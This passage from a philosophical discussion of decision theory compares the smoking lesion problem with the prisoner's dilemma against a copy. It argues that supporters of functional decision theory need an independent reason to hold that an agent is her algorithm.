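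The smoking lesion problem and the prisoner's dilemma against a copy show how one might compare reasons directly. Many people judge that one should smoke in the first case and cooperate in the second. The reason for smoking seems to be that abstaining would be good news about one's health but would not improve it. The reason for cooperating seems to be that the copy is certain to make the same choice. But if the agent's choice cannot affect the copy, cooperating also looks like a way of getting good news.

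Supporters of FDT can reply that the agent *is* the algorithm she shares with her copy, so her decision settles what both of them do. If their only reason for this claim is that it implies the agent should cooperate, they are using the verdict to justify the premise that was meant to support it. They need an independent reason to think that a person is an algorithm and not a particular human being. Otherwise they may have to accept, as followers of EDT do, that getting good news is sometimes a reason for acting, or give up the judgement that the agent should cooperate.

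Examining reasons in this way avoids using a theory's verdict on itself as support for the theory. It still relies on human judgement, and Hutcheson thought nobody could have a point of view outside all human judgement. At some stage a person has to accept a reason without a further reason for it. One person may find it obvious that she should prefer one act to another if it is certain to cause better results. A supporter of updateless theories who leaves $1,000 beside a full box has to reject that principle, and may find it just as obvious that she should carry out the policy she would have chosen beforehand.
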